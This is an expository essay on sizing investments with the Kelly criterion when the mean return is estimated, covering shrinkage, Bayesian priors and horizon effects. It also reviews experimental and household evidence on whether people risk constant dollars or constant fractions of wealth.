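More frequent data improve the estimate of the variance but not of the mean. Daily returns over 25 years give σ to within about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for annual returns. But the average growth of a price depends only on its starting and ending values, so the daily prices in between don't improve the estimate. It therefore makes sense to begin with an investor who knows the variance and has to estimate the mean.

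### Betting on an estimated mean

Let m̂ be the estimate, and suppose the investor holds a multiple k of the estimated Kelly fraction, so that f = km̂/σ². Growth above the safe rate is fm − f²σ²/2, where m is still the true mean. Substituting for f gives

kmm̂/σ² − k²m̂²/(2σ²).

Now average this over all the 25-year histories that the investor might have seen. The estimate m̂ is right on average, so the first term becomes km²/σ². But m̂² averages m² + τ², because errors in either direction make the square larger. Expected growth above the safe rate is therefore

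[km² − k²(m² + τ²)/2]/σ².

Its slope is zero at

k = m²/(m² + τ²).

For the fund, m and τ are equal, so the best multiple is one half.

| Kelly multiple | Growth above the safe rate, mean known | Expected growth above the safe rate, mean estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.9% | 0.75% |
| 1/2 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 3/4 | 1.9% | 0.75% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 0% |
| 3/2 | 1.5% | −3.0% |

An investor who bets the full Kelly fraction on the raw estimate does no better on average than someone who never buys the fund. The estimated Kelly fraction is 80% with a standard error of 80 percentage points. In 32% of histories it is negative or above 160%, and growth then falls below the safe rate. At half Kelly, growth falls below the safe rate in 16% of histories, nearly always because the estimate is negative and the investor sells a good fund short. An investor who refuses to sell short gets about 0.5% a year at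 full Kelly and 1.2% at the best multiple, 0.56 times the estimated Kelly fraction.

The best multiple is S²T/(S²T + 1), where S is the annual Sharpe ratio and T is the number of years of data. If S is 0.2, the best multiple is 0.8 with 100 years of data and 0.29 with ten.

The investor can't calculate this multiple directly because it depends on the unknown m. Replacing m² with m̂² makes the multiple too high, since m̂² is on average twice m² here. Subtracting τ² from m̂² removes the bias but gives a negative estimate of m² in 48% of histories.

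### The exponential investor's certainty equivalent

An exponential investor who applies the same multiple holds x = km̂/(aσ²) dollars. The gain in certainty equivalent is xm − ax²σ²/2, and its average over histories is

[km² − k²(m² + τ²)/2]/(aσ²).

This is the growth formula divided by a, so the best multiple is again m²/(m² + τ²), whatever the investor's risk aversion. With a = 0.00001, the average gain is $4,000 × k(1 − k), which is $1,000 at k = 1/2 and zero at k = 1. The gain for someone who knows the mean is $2,000.

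An exponential investor should strictly average utility, rather than certainty equivalents, over the possible histories, but this changes the best multiple only from 0.500 to 0.497.

Estimation error and risk aversion are separate reasons for caution, and their effects multiply. An investor with γ = 2 would hold half the Kelly fraction even if they knew the mean. If they instead estimate the mean at 5% from 25 years of data, they should halve the holding again, to 20% of wealth.

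### When the variance is also uncertain

The standard analysis is Kan and Zhou's *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty* (2007), which considers an investor who maximises the mean minus γ/2 times the variance. Kan and Zhou find that an investor who treats estimates as the true parameters can get very poor results. Even when the variance is known, such an investor would do better to hold no risky assets if the squared Sharpe ratio is below the number of assets divided by the number of periods. The fund in the running example is exactly at this threshold, since its squared Sharpe ratio (0.2²) and one asset divided by 25 periods both equal 0.04.

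If the investor estimates the variance from the same 25 annual returns, dividing by it causes a further problem. The estimate σ̂², the average squared deviation from the sample mean, is sometimes too low and sometimes too high, and the low values inflate the holding more than the high values reduce it. The holding is too large by 14% on average. For one asset, Kan and Zhou's best multiple of m̂/σ̂² is

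(T − 5)/T × S²/(S² + 1/T).

The first factor corrects for the uncertain variance, and the second is the one derived above. The next table applies the formulas to the fund for an investor with $100,000 and a relative risk aversion of 1.

| Rule | Multiple of m̂/σ̂² | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both estimates as true | 1 | −$1,140 |
| Correct the upward bias in the holding | 0.88 | −$400 |
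| Bayesian rule with a flat prior | 0.85 | −$220 |
| Correct only for the uncertain variance | 0.80 | $0 |
| Best multiple, if S is known | 0.40 | $910 |

The Bayesian rule starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the investor believes before seeing the data. Here the prior is flat, so it favours no value of the mean over any other. The Bayesian rule always beats the two rules above it but always loses to the next one, which has a multiple of 0.80. This is because the best multiple is below 0.80 for every possible Sharpe ratio, so any multiple above 0.80 takes too much risk for every fund. With daily data, the first factor is almost exactly 1, and the best multiple for this fund goes back to about one half.

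With N assets, the average loss from estimating the means is N/(2γT) a year. For γ = 1, this rises from 2% with one fund to 20% with ten. In one of Kan and Zhou's examples, an investor with γ = 3 chooses among ten assets whose best mix has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.2. The investor needs 296 months of data, nearly 25 years, before the usual formula does better than the safe asset.

Estimation also changes which assets to hold. With known parameters, all investors with exponential utility divide their money between the safe asset and the tangency portfolio. Kan and Zhou prove that this division is never optimal when the investor has to estimate the tangency portfolio. Adding some of the estimated minimum-variance portfolio, the least risky mix of the risky assets, improves the average result. That mix depends only on the covariances, so errors in the means can't distort it. *Optimal Portfolio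 Choice* (2024) extends these results to fat-tailed returns.

### Half Kelly as a prior belief

A Bayesian investor with exponential utility can allow for an uncertain mean directly. Suppose the investor knows the variance σ² and, after seeing the data, believes that m is normal with mean m̄ and variance τ². Next year's excess return is then normal with mean m̄ and variance σ² + τ², because the investor could be wrong about the average as well as unlucky. The rule becomes

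x = m̄/(a(σ² + τ²)),

a result that Markov also gives for several assets. With a flat prior and an estimate of 5%, the holding is $76,900, only 4% below the usual $80,000.

This looks inconsistent with the advice to cut the holding by half. The difference comes from the flat prior, which treats an excess mean of 50% as no less plausible in advance than one of 5%, and so takes the estimate at face value. An investor who thinks large excess means are rare should be more sceptical. Suppose the true excess means of the funds on offer are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s. Bayes' rule then shrinks the estimate to

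m̄ = m̂ × s²/(s² + τ²).

If s is also 5%, an estimate of 5% shrinks to 2.5%, and the exponential investor holds $39,200. Nearly all of the reduction comes from shrinking the mean, and the remaining uncertainty about the mean lowers the holding by only another 2%.

Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, derives the same factor for a growth investor and shows that it applies to any objective that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. Half Kelly on the raw estimate is then the same bet as full Kelly on the shrunken one. An investor who shrinks the estimate and also halves the bet to allow for estimation error counts the same error twice.

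Li turns this into an upper limit for people who develop trading strategies. If no available strategy has a Sharpe ratio above ρ, and someone fits d parameters to n independent periods, they should bet at most

1/(1 + d/(ρ²n))

of the estimated Kelly fraction. With one parameter, 25 years of data and ρ = 0.2, the limit is exactly one half. With ten fitted parameters it is 9%. Li therefore treats half Kelly as a ceiling for someone who has used up what the data can support, not as a number that is right for everyone.

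Searching for a good fund makes the estimates even less reliable. If 20 independent funds all had an excess mean of zero and a standard deviation of 25%, the best 25-year record among them would still show an average excess return of about 9% a year. Taken at face value, that record implies a Kelly fraction of about 150% for a fund that isn't worth holding. Li deducts an allowance for the number of candidates before deciding how much to bet.

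Whether half is the right multiple for an ordinary share fund depends on where the prior is centred. Shares as a class have a much longer record than any one fund, so an investor might reasonably expect an excess mean of 5% before looking at the fund's own returns. If s and τ are both 5%, an estimate of 10% shrinks to 7.5%, so the investor should hold three quarters of the estimated Kelly fraction. But an estimate of 2% rises to 3.5%, and the investor should hold 1.75 times the estimated fraction. Halving every bet makes sense for a strategy that probably doesn't work, but it is too pessimistic for a broad share fund, at least as a response to estimation error alone.

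### Learning while investing

Unknown odds are easier to handle for a Kelly bettor than for most investors, because expected log wealth after a toss depends on the bettor's beliefs about the coin's chance of heads only through their average, p̄. The best stake is therefore a fraction 2p̄ − 1 of wealth. Suppose the bettor's prior is equivalent to 100 earlier tosses, half of them heads, and the coin then lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. The average belief is 110/200, or 55%, so the stake is 10% of wealth, half of the 20% the bettor would stake using the raw frequency of 60%. After one more head, the stake rises to 10.4%.

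Browne and Whitt (1996), in *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion*, showed that a bettor with log utility should keep betting the Kelly fraction for their current beliefs as evidence comes in, and extended the result to continuous time. The fraction changes as those beliefs change, but the bettor still doesn't have to plan ahead.

Other investors do. An uncertain mean links the returns of different years, because a fund that is worse than expected is worse every year. Over H years, ordinary variation adds σ²H to the variance of the total return, while uncertainty about the mean adds τ²H². At a safe rate of zero, an exponential investor who has to choose one dollar amount for the whole period should hold

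x = m̄/(a(σ² + τ²H)).

With m̄ and τ both 5%, this is $76,900 for one year, $57,100 for ten and $40,000 for 25.

*Learning and Portfolio Decisions for HARA Investors* (Longo and Mainini, 2015) solves the continuous-time problem of an investor who can trade and learn along the way, and its formulas imply the same starting amounts even with those advantages. Poor returns reduce wealth and also lower the investor's estimate of future returns, so the investor holds less to protect against both happening at once. If the investor still expects 5% after ten of the 25 years, the holding rises from $40,000 to $56,000, because less time remains for a mistake about the mean to build up.

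Power-utility investors may hold more or less than Merton's fraction, depending on γ. With 25 years ahead and the same beliefs, an investor with γ = 2 starts with two thirds of Merton's fraction, or 27% of wealth instead of 40%. The log investor puts the current m̄ into Merton's rule. An investor with γ = 0.5 holds more than Merton's fraction, because the chance that the fund is much better than expected matters more to them than the chance that it is worse. Over ten years, they start with 1.67 times Merton's fraction. Over 25 years, they have no best plan, because the small chance of a very high mean makes their expected utility infinite.

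Markov concludes instead that uncertainty about the mean should reduce the log investor's leverage as the horizon gets longer. The investor in this model maximises expected log wealth minus λ/2 times the variance of log wealth. With a known mean, the best fraction is the Kelly fraction divided by 1 + λ, so λ = 1 gives half Kelly. Half Kelly here comes from the investor's dislike of fluctuations in log wealth and does not depend on estimation error.

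When Markov makes the mean uncertain, the published formula for the best fraction is m/((1 + λ)(σ² + τ²H)). But it counts τ² once too often. An uncertain mean increases the variance of log wealth without lowering its expected value, so the fraction should be

f = m/((1 + λ)σ² + λτ²H).

At λ = 0, this is the ordinary Kelly fraction at every horizon, which agrees with Browne and Whitt. At λ = 1 and a horizon of 25 years, it is 27% of wealth, while the published formula gives 20%. So leverage should fall as the horizon lengthens for an investor who also dislikes variance, but not for one who only wants growth.

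Past returns may also help to predict future ones, which can make shares more attractive over long horizons. In *Investing for the Long Run when Returns Are Predictable*, Barberis finds enough predictability to justify holding substantially more in shares at longer horizons, even after allowing for parameter uncertainty. A long-horizon investor who ignores that uncertainty may hold far too much in shares.

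### An unknown variance and infinite penalties

When the variance is also uncertain, the standard flat prior gives the exponential investor a Student's t forecast for next year's return, here with 24 degrees of freedom. Expected utility is then minus infinity, even with one dollar in the fund. This happens because the penalty for holding x dollars contains the factor exp(a²x²v/2), which grows exponentially with the variance v, while the investor's probability density for v falls only as a power of v.

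The problem comes entirely from implausibly large variances. After 25 annual returns with a sample standard deviation of 25%, the investor puts the chance that the true standard deviation exceeds 100% at about one in 30 billion. Ruling out such values restores a sensible answer. If the sample mean is 5% and the investor caps the standard deviation at 100% a year, the best holding is about $70,400. A cap of 1,000% gives the same result, and the holding starts to depend on the cap only at around 2,000%.

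A prior whose tail falls fast enough also works. Markov uses a gamma distribution for the variance, whose tail falls exponentially. Expected utility is then finite up to a limit on the holding, which is about $1.96 million if the investor is roughly as uncertain about the variance as someone who has seen 25 annual returns. With the mean known to be 5%, the best holding is $79,900, so uncertainty about the variance hardly matters. A lognormal prior for the variance wouldn't help, because its tail falls too slowly. A floor of −100% on the fund's return would solve the problem without any restriction on the prior, as it does for fat tails in general.

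The econometrician John Geweke pointed out a parallel weakness of power utility in 2001. Suppose all of an investor's wealth is in a fund, and the forecast for the fund's log return follows a Student's t distribution. Utility is proportional to the exponential of (1 − γ) times the log return, and the average of that exponential is infinite. Expected utility is therefore minus infinity if γ is above 1 and plus infinity if γ is below 1. A slightly different prior can make expected utility finite, so the investor's choice can depend on beliefs about extreme events that no data could test.

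Log utility avoids this problem because it averages the log return, and that average is finite. In continuous time, expected growth depends only on the investor's average beliefs about the mean and the variance. With the beliefs above, these are 5% and 0.068, so the Kelly investor puts 73% of wealth in the risky asset.

### Options as protection

*Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki, 2025) proposes a different remedy. In its model, a share's price is either multiplied or divided by the same factor each round, with equal probability, and bonds pay 5%. If the true factor is 1.5, the Kelly investor puts 20% of wealth into the share. An investor who wrongly believes the factor is 3 puts in 46%, and their wealth then grows by 4.7% a round, less than the 4.9% from bonds alone (both are logarithmic growth rates).

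The investor can also trade put options, which give the right to sell the share at a fixed price. If the investor's parameters are correct, options add nothing, because a mix of shares and bonds can reproduce their payoff. A portfolio that has bought puts does better than the ordinary Kelly portfolio if the share moves more than the investor expected, and one that has sold puts does better if it moves less. Lillo and colleagues split the money between one portfolio of each kind. They prove that the total grows in the long run at the same rate as whichever portfolio does better, since the other eventually becomes a negligible part of it.

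The protection takes time to work. With an even split, the investor's average growth per round can fall short of the better portfolio's by up to ln 2 divided by the number of rounds. This maximum shortfall is 14 percentage points per round over five rounds and 0.2 over 300. In simulations, the combination did not beat the two portfolios over five rounds but matched the better one over 300.

Lillo and colleagues overstate their result when they write that "the estimation risk has been fully eliminated". Their model prices the options with the investor's own mistaken value of u, so the gains come from trading with someone who makes the same mistake. Options also don't protect against a wrong estimate of the probability of a rise. If u is correct, shares and bonds can still reproduce the option, so an investor with the wrong probability gets the same payoff with or without options. An error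 in the probability is an error in the share's mean return, which for the running fund is by far the harder parameter to estimate.

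## What people do with real money: dollars, fractions or neither

After a gain, an investor with exponential utility keeps the same number of dollars at risk, while one with log or power utility keeps the same fraction of wealth at risk. Economists can test which rule people follow without knowing anyone's a or γ, by watching how risky holdings change when wealth does. Suppose an investor has half their wealth in shares and becomes 10% richer. The fraction of wealth at risk then falls to 45.5% under exponential utility and stays at 50% under power utility. An investor between the two might add 5% to the holding, so that the fraction falls to 47.7%. That investor's absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, and their relative risk aversion rises.

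The test works only if the researcher can measure the person's wealth and the person understood the choice and acted on it. Those conditions are hard to meet together.

### Sixty-one players and a biased coin

Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each to bet on a simulated coin. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. For 30 minutes, players could stake any part of their balance on heads or tails at even money, as often as they liked. They kept their final balance up to a maximum of $250, which they learned about only if a winning bet would take them to it.

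The Kelly stake on this coin is 20% of the balance, or $5 on the first flip. Haghani and Dewey simulated players who always staked the same fraction, and found that those staking anywhere from 10% to 20% reached the cap about 95% of the time, while those staking 5% or 40% reached it about 70% of the time.

| Result | The 61 players | Always staking 10% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the cap | 21% | about 95% |
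| Went bust | 28% | almost none |
| Average payout | $91 | just under $240 |

Here "reached the cap" means finishing with at least $200, and "went bust" means finishing with less than $2. The other 51% of players ended with $75 on average.

The comparison is a little unfair to the players. The 95% figure requires about 300 bets, one every six seconds, but the players averaged 119 (7,253 in total), partly because those who went bust or reached the cap stopped early. With 119 bets, someone staking 20% reaches $250 about two thirds of the time and has only about a 1% chance of finishing below $2. A shortage of bets therefore can't explain why 28% of the players went bust.

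Individual players swung between betting far too little and far too much, although the average stake was a sensible-sounding 15% of the balance. Eighteen bet everything on a single flip. Quite a few thought it best to raise the stake after a loss, whereas a Kelly bettor would lower it and an exponential bettor would leave it alone.

Several players bet small, constant amounts, in line with exponential utility, apparently to avoid going broke. This is safe but slow, since a player who stakes $1 on every flip gains 20 cents a flip on average and has about $85 after 300 flips. A player who stakes $5 every time gains fast enough to reach the cap, but has a 13% chance of losing the whole $25 first.

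A bet on tails loses 20 cents per dollar on average, so it lowers expected utility under any risk-averse utility function. Yet two thirds of the players bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times. Players who often bet on tails were more likely to do so just after a run of heads, as if tails were due, although three quarters of those who answered a question about it afterwards said they believed the coin favoured heads. If players misjudged which side to back, how much they staked may be a poor guide to their attitude to risk.

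Only five players had heard of the Kelly criterion, and it didn't obviously help them. One barely doubled the $25, and another broke even after about 100 flips. Haghani and Dewey found no mention of the criterion in introductory finance and trading syllabuses at five leading US business schools.

### Small stakes and the cap

The game is better evidence of skill than of preferences, because $25 is a tiny part of most people's wealth. A person with log utility and $100,000 in the bank would want to stake about $20,000 on this coin. On the last flip, they should therefore stake their whole game balance, or just enough to reach the cap. Earlier in the game they should stake less, because losing the whole balance means missing the remaining bets.

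The constant bets are equally hard to interpret. If exponential utility of wealth made $5 the best stake, a would have to be about 0.04, and the same person would put no more than $20 into the fund from the running example. Rabin found the same absurdity in refusals of small bets. These players more likely treated the $25 as separate from the rest of their wealth.

The cap also violates an assumption of Kelly's argument, that more money is always useful. A player with $240 who stakes the Kelly fraction risks $48 to gain at most $10. Haghani and Dewey suggest starting at 10% or 15% and cutting the fraction as the cap approaches. A player who does this will seem to have rising relative risk aversion, whatever their utility function. The experimenters had good reason for a cap, though, because without one, 300 bets at the Kelly fraction would turn $25 into a median of about $10,500 and an average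 of $3.2 million.

What the experiment does establish is that a constant fraction isn't something financially trained people hit upon by themselves in half an hour.

### Bets that barely respond to the odds

Haghani and Dewey kept the chance of heads fixed. In *Edge & Endowment Insensitivity in Bet Sizing*, Atanasov, Dana and colleagues (2019) varied it from round to round, which tests both rules at once. When the chance rises from 55% to 60%, the Kelly stake doubles from 10% to 20% of the balance, and the exponential bettor's dollar stake also roughly doubles.

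Across 6,148 bets, the 103 participants barely adjusted their stakes to the odds. When the Kelly stake rose by 10% of the balance, the actual stake rose by 2.4% of the balance. A person with a fixed a or γ would not bet this way. Someone who stakes 15% of their balance whether the chance of heads is 55% or 70% acts as if γ were 0.66 on the first coin and 2.8 on the second. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the tendency to misjudge probabilities could account for less than half of this weak response. Participants also underestimated how much more profitable a better coin is. A bet at 60% earns twice as much on average as a bet of the same size at 55%, and one at 70% earns four times as much.

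The fraction people staked also fell as their balance grew. Atanasov and colleagues equate this with steeply increasing relative risk aversion. They suspect that people think in dollars, as in "I have $100. I will bet $10." This resembles the exponential rule only superficially, because an exponential bettor would respond strongly to the odds.

A second group of 109 people saw the Kelly stake on the screen in dollars and cents before every bet. They responded to the odds much more, staking an extra 6.8% of the balance where the rule called for an extra 10%, but the fraction they staked still fell as their balance grew. Difficulty with arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because they didn't have to calculate the stake. Indifference might explain it, since a player in the sample screen begins with 50 cents, and someone playing for a few cents could easily keep typing similar amounts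 without thinking.

Some anecdotal evidence comes from people with more to lose. O'Reilly's *Quants on the Job*, an excerpt from a book on financial risk, describes traders who kept careful records of everyone's bets. Even the best traders were bad at choosing how much to bet. They nearly always bet less than the Kelly amount, bet more when they were wrong than when they were right, and occasionally made very large bets that no reasonable theory could justify.

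### Merton's problem in the laboratory

A cleaner test is to give people Merton's problem and fit his formulas to their choices. *Risk Aversion in a Dynamic Asset Allocation Experiment* (Carrillo, Brocas and colleagues, 2015) does this, and the same team's companion paper, *Skewness Seeking in a Dynamic Portfolio Choice Experiment* (Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues, 2017), gives the full design.

In *Investment Behaviour in the Laboratory*, Pulido, de Montaignact and Engle-Warnic recruited 120 people at the University of Southern California and lost three to a software fault. Each participant began with $3 and divided it between a safe asset that paid 3% a period and a risky one whose return was normal, with a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 55%. Participants could not borrow or sell short. After each period they saw the result and divided the new balance. Each path lasted ten periods,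 and the balance was reset to $3 before the next. Each person completed 15 paths, making 150 choices, and was paid for one path drawn at random.

The design addresses two common problems, inaction and misunderstanding. Participants who did nothing in a period earned no return, not even the safe 3%, so hardly anyone skipped a choice. Before starting, they had 40 minutes of instruction, five practice paths and a quiz. However, they had only ten seconds for the first choice on a path and six for each later one.

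Carrillo and colleagues fitted Merton's HARA family of utility functions, which includes both exponential and power utility. More than half of the participants fell between the two: the dollars they put at risk rose with wealth, but less than proportionally, so the fraction at risk declined. In the published version, *Risk Aversion in a Dynamic Asset Allocation Experiment* (2018), this type is still the most common, though people differed a great deal. Participants also took somewhat more risk after a gain than the model predicts, but the 2015 version calls this effect small. When Carrillo and colleagues treated each session as one investor, the result was closer to constant relative risk aversion, but still statistically different from it.

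This pattern seems to fit neither rule, but it could also come from a power investor who counts some outside money as wealth. Suppose a participant puts $1.50 at risk with a balance of $3 and $2.40 with a balance of $6, so the fraction falls from 50% to 40%. Each amount is 30% of the sum of the balance and $2, which is what a power investor would choose if they counted $2 of outside money. Choices over the balance alone can't distinguish that person from one whose relative risk aversion rises with wealth. Either way, participants didn't count all their outside money. If they had, they would have put the whole balance into the risky asset nearly every time.

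Participants also put far more at risk than the Kelly rule recommends. The excess mean is 3% and the variance is 0.3025, so the continuous-time Kelly fraction is about 10%. The average portfolio had a standard deviation of 27%, which implies about half the balance in the risky asset, or five times the Kelly fraction. Someone who kept this up would see their money grow about 2 percentage points a period more slowly than in the safe asset. The mistake is small with $3 and ten periods, but these participants weren't maximising growth.

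Participants' choices in later rounds raise doubts about whether any risk-averse utility function describes them. Brocas and colleagues added a ticket that cost $1 and had a 4% chance of paying $20, for an average return of 80 cents. Nobody who maximises a concave utility function would buy it. Yet 98 of the 117 participants bought at least one, and 64 kept buying into the final part of the experiment. The buyers weren't simply fond of risk, either. A risk-lover would also have put the rest of the balance into the risky asset, which buyers did in only 96 of 1,416 purchases.

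### A larger sample from the Netherlands

Students in a laboratory may not resemble other people. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2026), in *Bounding risk aversion*, analysed an earlier experiment on 1,182 members of a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide a budget between two assets. Only one of the two would pay out, and each had an equal chance of being that one.

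These choices can distinguish log utility from exponential utility. Suppose one asset costs twice as much as the other. A person with log utility buys twice as many units of the cheaper asset, while a person with exponential utility buys a fixed number more. If the budget doubles, the first person keeps the same ratio between the two assets and the second keeps the same difference.

People's choices were noisy. Demuynck and Hjertstrand could reconcile them with expected utility, with any utility function, only by assuming that participants misjudged prices or probabilities by 21% on average. The average error rose to 28% when they also required everyone to have constant relative risk aversion. They regard this increase as moderate, so a single γ per person describes the choices nearly as well as a more flexible curve, though neither describes them closely.

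This result supports power utility less than it seems to, because Demuynck and Hjertstrand applied only their test for constant relative risk aversion to the data. They also set out a matching test for constant absolute risk aversion, and exponential utility might have fitted about as well. The median γ was also very low, at about 0.3. An investor with that γ would put around 250% of their wealth into the fund, which again suggests that people judge small experimental payoffs separately from the rest of their money.

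### Households and their savings

Household portfolios avoid the problem of small stakes. Rich households tend to hold a larger share of their wealth in risky assets than poor ones, but this comparison doesn't show how a household's risk-taking changes with its wealth, since people who like risk may have become rich by taking it. Chiappori and Paiella (2011), in *Relative Risk Aversion Is Constant*, therefore followed the same Italian households over time. When a household's financial wealth changed, the share it held in risky assets hardly changed, and the small relation they found was not statistically significant. This was also true of households whose income had changed a lot.

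A household that never trades can produce the same result, so this evidence against a fixed dollar holding is weaker than it looks. Suppose a household has $50,000 in shares and $50,000 in cash. If the shares rise by 10% and the household does nothing, the fraction of its wealth in shares rises to 52.4%. If share prices don't change and it saves another $5,000 in cash, the fraction falls to 47.6%. Wealth rises by 5% in both cases. Across many households, the two effects can cancel, and inertia then looks like a preference for a constant fraction.

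Brunnermeier and Nagel (2008), in *Do Wealth Fluctuations Generate Time-Varying Risk Aversion?*, found that inertia of this kind is common. They used about 20 years of data on American households, mainly to test a theory that people first secure their accustomed standard of living with safe assets and invest the rest more boldly. If so, the fraction of wealth held in risky assets should rise as people get wealthier. Among households that owned stocks, it didn't, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a large effect. Brunnermeier and Nagel also calculated what each portfolio would have looked like if the household had not bought or sold any risky assets, and the result was close to the actual portfolio. They conclude that constant relative risk aversion describes well how portfolios vary with wealth, but can't explain why people trade so little.

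Liu, Yang and Cai (2013), in *Does Relative Risk Aversion Vary with Wealth?*, dispute that reading of the American data. They argue that earlier studies ignored the separate effect of wages and assumed that all households respond alike. After correcting for both, they find that relative risk aversion varies with wealth, and that households reduce their risky share after a large fall in income.

Future wages are part of an investor's wealth, but brokerage statements leave them out. Suppose a power investor has $100,000 in savings and future wages worth $300,000, and wants 20% of total wealth in shares. The investor holds $80,000 in shares, or 80% of savings. If savings double, the holding rises to $100,000, which is only 50% of savings. A researcher who saw only the savings would conclude that relative risk aversion had increased, although it is constant.

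In *Wealth Fluctuations and Risk Preferences*, Meeuwis (2020) uses this to test whether risk aversion changes with wealth. In the example, a 10% rise in savings alone lowers the share of savings at risk from 80% to about 75%, and a 10% rise in wages alone raises it to 86%. If both rise by 10%, it stays at 80%. So with constant relative risk aversion the two responses should roughly cancel, and any remainder reflects a change in risk aversion. Meeuwis measured both responses in the records of millions of American retirement savers from 2006 to 2018. A lasting 10% rise in pay increased the equity share by 0.4%, or by 1.8% among people who made substantial changes to their portfolios that year. Good investment returns reduced it slightly. The effect of pay was larger, so Meeuwis infers that people become less risk-averse as they get richer.

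In Meeuwis's model, a permanent 10% rise in income lowers relative risk aversion by only 1.7%, whereas exponential utility implies that a 10% rise in wealth raises it by 10%. The estimate also depends on the model. Most people in the sample rarely touch their retirement accounts, and more than 80% of the changes in their portfolios come from asset returns rather than trades. Meeuwis has to estimate how people would invest if they paid attention, and how closely wages follow the stock market.

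Meeuwis also reviews two Swedish studies with similar results. Calvet, Campbell and Sodini used investment returns to isolate changes in wealth, and found that households took more risk as they became richer. Calvet and Sodini compared twins and found that the richer twin held a considerably larger share in risky assets. Twins share much of their background, but one may still be richer than the other because of a greater willingness to take risks.

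In *Risk Aversion and Wealth*, Paravisini and Rappoport studied people who lend to strangers through an online platform. Lenders choose a portfolio each time they invest, so inertia matters less than in a retirement account. When their homes lost value, lenders became more risk-averse, even after allowing for changes in what they expected from the loans. This implies that relative risk aversion falls as wealth rises, the opposite of what Carrillo and colleagues found in the laboratory.

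The household studies therefore disagree about whether the risky share stays constant or rises a little with wealth. None of them finds anything like the fall from 50% to 45.5% that a fixed value of a implies when wealth rises by 10%. Inertia could hide part of such a fall, since an exponential investor has to sell shares after every rise in the market, but it is unlikely to hide nearly all of it in so many different samples.

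Evidence that people risk a constant fraction of their wealth doesn't show that they risk the Kelly fraction, which requires a relative risk aversion of γ = 1. The lenders' relative risk aversion had a median of 1.62 and an average of 2.85. By Merton's rule, investors with those values would put 49% and 28% of their wealth into the fund, compared with 80% for a Kelly investor.
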